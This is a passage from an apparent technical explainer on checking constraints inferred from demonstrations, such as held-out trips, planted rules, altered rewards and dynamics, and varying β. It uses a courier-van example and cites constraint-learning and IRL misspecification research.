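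### Checks before use

In a real application, the true constraint is unknown, so an engineer has to look for errors in the inferred one indirectly. Each of the following checks can reveal only some errors.

**Held-out demonstrations** reveal spurious constraints. The engineer sets aside some demonstrations before the inference and later runs the filter on them. If the demonstrators obeyed the rules, every intervention is a false alarm or at least a sign of excess caution. If the learner has wrongly banned the ring road, which the courier occasionally uses, ten held-out trips have a 72 per cent chance of exposing the mistake and thirty have a 98 per cent chance. Holding out whole trips or tasks is best, because neighbouring steps of one trip are nearly identical. This check can't reveal a missed constraint, since a filter that never intervenes passes it.

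The engineer can use a **planted constraint** to test whether the method misses constraints. The engineer asks the demonstrators to obey an additional rule, such as treating a particular side street as closed, and repeats the whole inference without telling the learner about it. The result shows whether the method can find a rule of that kind and how far off the inferred boundary is. The test also provides a known failure set for choosing δ.

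Researchers do much the same when they add constraints to simulated tasks. For example, *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints on the order and timing of events and compares them with known ones in four environments. The learned constraints were often written differently from the true ones, but policies trained with the learned ones had an average violation rate of 7.8 per cent.

The planted rule should be about as hard to find as the rule that matters. In the courier's case, a ban on a route two minutes faster than B raises the log-likelihood by 2.02 nats per trip. With the yard closed, banning a route exactly as fast as B adds 0.63 nats, and banning the ring road adds 0.13. Finding the first ban is therefore weak evidence that the learner would find the others. Planting several bans of different kinds shows where detection begins to fail.

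**Changing the reward** gives the agent a reason to go where the demonstrator had none. In simulation, the engineer can move the goal, add roadworks or place a reward inside an area that should be off limits. If the agent enters a forbidden area, the learner has missed a constraint or mistaken a ban for a modest penalty. If the agent can't complete a task that a person can complete safely, the learner has probably forbidden too much. Someone still has to judge which routes are acceptable, so this check works best with planted constraints.

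**Changing the dynamics** can reveal whether a boundary is specific to one machine. The engineer can reduce the simulated van's braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s² and see whether the filter still stops it before the gate. The engineer can also repeat the inference with demonstrations from both versions. If the boundary at 10 m/s moves from 10 to 20 metres, the learner has found a tube and will need to recompute it for every vehicle. *ILCL* includes a similar physical test, in which a robot used a constraint learned in simulation to insert a peg into shallow holes at three new slopes. The test was qualitative, so it shows that transfer can work but not how often.

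Work on learning rewards gives another reason to make this check. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of a demonstrator is robust to wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that many of these models leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee transfer, even when the dynamics change by an arbitrarily small amount. These results make it risky to assume that a small change in a machine has a small effect, although they are about rewards rather than constraints.

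**Varying β** shows which bans depend on how careful the learner assumes the demonstrator to be. The engineer repeats the inference with β halved and doubled. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the courier's learner bans the yard every time but leaves the ring road open when β is 2. The ring road ban depends mainly on an assumption about carelessness, so the engineer should look for more evidence before enforcing it. Skalse and Abate find that, when inferring rewards, a model with a finite β is robust to many kinds of error but one that assumes perfect optimality is robust to none, which is a reason not to treat an infinite β as the safe choice.

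A ban that survives every value of β can still be wrong, for example because the nominal model omits a toll.
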